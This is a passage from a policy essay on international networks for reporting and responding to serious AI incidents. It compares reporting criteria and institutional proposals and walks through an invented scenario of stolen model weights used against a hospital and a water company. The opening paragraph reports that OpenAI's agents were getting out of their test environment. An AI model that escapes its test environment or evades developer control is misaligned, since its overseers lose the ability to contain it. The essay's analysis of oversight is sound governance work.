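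The early warnings at OpenAI show the opposite problem. Under the paper's summary, an office would escalate a case if an AI system "has evaded the control" of its developer. The question in criterion 3 is narrower, covering only whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to stop the system. On 27 June, OpenAI's agents were already getting out of their test environment, but OpenAI could still have stopped them. An office using the summary's wording could have escalated the case then, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, while one using the question's wording would probably have discarded it. A network should use the broader wording, because a developer that can stop its agents may not realise that it needs to.

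### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They identify four design patterns that can cause authorities to miss incidents:

- Laws wait for confirmed harm, which the developer may never see.
- Officials judge each incident separately. One fake image may look minor, while millions of them do not.
- Some thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can test quickly. Before reporting an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to work out which obligations apply and what breaks them.
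- Rules written for single events do not fit continuing harm, such as the psychological effects of chatbots.

Waiting for harm is the most damaging of these for a network meant mainly to give early warning. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding who must report it.

That exercise would also show which incidents need a source other than developers. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaigns, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

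### What institutions have people proposed?

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has published several of the main proposals. In December 2025, it held a closed session with 36 experts from 12 countries as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London that year. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records ideas that gained notable support there, though not consensus.

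According to the participants, incidents mostly become known through journalism, social media and lawsuits. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, confidentiality clauses often prevent the two firms from seeing each other's data, so each can blame the other. Participants proposed compulsory reports for severe incidents and channels for reporting near misses voluntarily. They also wanted national incident databases, shared international ones, and a way for staff to raise concerns outside the normal chain of command.

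Participants in the session also warned that without enforcement, a reporting duty only documents incidents faster, and that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret what developers tell them or the authority to act on it.

The Future Society had already called for a US incident database, which Stanford's AI institute and the Federation of American Scientists also support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In May 2026, The Future Society published a broader plan with six pillars, which Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* describes. Under the plan, governments, international bodies and frontier developers would use infrastructure spread across countries to detect incidents, prepare for them and respond together. The Future Society's *International AI governance* lists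 common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response as the aims of its incident work.

In two further articles in October, The Future Society argues that governments need to be able to detect and handle incidents at home, and also need dedicated channels for warning other countries. Domestic capacity is easy to neglect, because governments can announce a channel at a summit, while a trained office takes years of funding. But a channel is of little use if nobody at either end can interpret a technical warning.

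Chatham House, a British think tank, focuses on what governments can agree before a crisis. Diplomats can draft a framework first and leave disputes about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until governments decide whether to bring it into force. International organisations can act sooner because they can write protocols within their existing mandates. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

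In their case studies of earlier crises, Wilkinson and colleagues found that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. This supports Chatham House's advice to prepare early. But if a protocol postpones hard disputes such as the one over sovereignty, countries may contact each other quickly and then argue at length when one asks another to shut down a server.

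### Where do the proposals disagree?

The proposals all call for governments to prepare before a major incident and share warnings across borders, but they differ on what should be compulsory. The Athens participants would leave near misses to voluntary channels. The warnings at OpenAI are a good reason to make at least a few kinds of report compulsory. Ortega would also require developers to prepare a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier model.

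*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would instead require governments to notify each other within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. California's figure for catastrophic damage is 5,000 times higher than this financial threshold. Clear numbers make the rule easy to apply, but it still requires notification only after harm has occurred.

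Whether to create a new body or use existing ones depends on the task. *Incident reporting* proposes sending notices through secure contact points that governments already have, which is the quickest way to start. But Gomez and colleagues think only a central body with data from several developers could find most patterns of related incidents. A small secretariat could do that work from summaries and would not need the power to give orders, while national offices handled emergencies directly with each other.

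China's role is harder to settle. Karson and Koh favour a direct channel between Washington and Beijing. They note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Chinese officials already have a domestic category for such events. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models started with a coalition that included neither the United States nor China. According to The Future Society, thirty countries and the EU had endorsed it by November. The Call proposes that those countries begin by agreeing on rules they can verify.

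These approaches are compatible. A coalition could begin without China and still send it urgent warnings, and the US-China channel could carry technical facts that neither government would share with thirty others.

### One incident, hour by hour

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make, including what action follows a report. The following illustration is about that choice. The incident, countries and times are invented.

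Each member of this minimal network has one office staffed day and night. The office can demand information from companies in its territory and order them to suspend a service for up to 48 hours. It must warn any country at risk, including those outside the network. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness, so small countries might share an office.

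Thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model from a developer in country A. They run the copy on rented servers in country D and use it to attack a hospital in country B and a water company in country C.

| Time | What happens | Origin of the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 | The developer sees someone copying its model to an outside server. Staff cut the connection but cannot tell whether the thieves got a full copy. | New: the developer has to monitor its own model files |
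| Hour 2 | The developer tells A's office when the theft happened, what kind of model it was and which server received the data. | Health: one listed event is enough to require notice |
| Hour 3 | A's office warns all the others, which may use the details only for defence. | Finance: unprompted disclosure, with limits on use |
| Hour 9 | The hospital in B loses access to its records. B's office removes patient data from the attack logs, shares them, and consents in advance to their use in stopping the attack. | Finance: consent to pass information on |
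| Hour 10 | The water company in C finds the same attack tools. C's office tells other utilities how to block them. | Computer emergency teams: technical warnings to likely victims |
| Hour 11 | At A's request, the developer compares the logs with its model's behaviour and reports a probable match. The stolen data and the attacks both lead to a hosting company in D. | New: developers must answer when an office asks whose model is responsible |
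| Hour 12 | D's office reviews the evidence and orders the company to suspend the servers, preserve their contents and not warn the customer. The attacks stop. | Finance: a temporary hold, and secrecy towards the suspect |
| Hour 60 | The order expires unless a court in D has extended it. | New: a legal time limit on suspending AI servers |
| Day 30 | Independent investigators publish a first account. | Aviation: investigation separate from punishment |

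The developer's report at hour 2 meets criterion 3, so A's office does not have to wait for a victim. The office's warning leaves out how the developer trained the model. It could include a digital fingerprint of the stolen files for hosting companies to search for, although the thieves could defeat a simple fingerprint by changing the files slightly.

Only someone in D can stop the copy. The developer cannot suspend it the way it could suspend a customer's account, and A's government has no authority over the servers. B and C can disconnect their own victims, but the thieves could then target others. D's office therefore needs the power to order a suspension and enough evidence to decide for itself whether to use it.

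The first public account would give the dates, the kind of incident, the countries affected and how long each office took to respond. Investigators would also report any warning that an office received and failed to pass on. They would withhold details of any software flaw that companies had not yet fixed, the hospital's name if it objected, and anything that would help someone use the stolen model.

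A slower rule would change the result. The theft alone would probably not meet *Incident reporting*'s thresholds, so the 48 hours would start with the attack on the hospital at hour 9. They would end at hour 57, which is 45 hours after D suspends the servers in the illustration.

The illustration makes detection look too easy. In 2026, developers took weeks to understand what their own agents were doing, and thieves would try harder to hide their activity. If the developer missed the theft, B and C would have to start from their own logs and ask every frontier developer whether it recognised the attack. The offices would also have to keep looking for other copies after the hospital had recovered.

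### What if one country refuses?

If D refuses to act, the network can no longer contain the attack. B and C can block the servers' addresses, but the thieves can move to new ones. A could send D a formal legal request, which might take months. If the hosting company has a parent in A, A's government could pressure the parent, though an order might force the company to break D's law. Financial intelligence units could look for the payments for the servers, but that would not help in the first hours if the thieves had paid in advance.

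D might have a good reason to refuse. The evidence could be wrong, or a government could be using a supposed security incident to silence a website it dislikes. The network should therefore let D's office ask for more evidence, but require it to answer within an hour or two and explain any refusal. Assessors could later publish how often each office refused and why. That might discourage careless refusals, but it would not stop a government from refusing in order to protect the attackers.

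If A refuses, the others get no warning. The hospital would not have the six hours between A's alert and the attack to disconnect important systems or check its backups. B's logs might still lead to the hosting company, and D could still suspend the servers. But nobody outside A would know that the attackers had a stolen frontier model, so nobody would look for other copies.

A refusal by C would do less damage. The other offices would lose a second set of logs, and the water company might wait longer for help, but the offices could still trace and stop the servers. They should warn C anyway, because its water supply would be at risk whatever its government had decided.

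A coalition without the United States and China would be in a similar position to a network without A. It would often learn about a dangerous model only after an attack had begun, because most frontier developers would be outside the coalition. It could still suspend copies of the model running on its members' territory.
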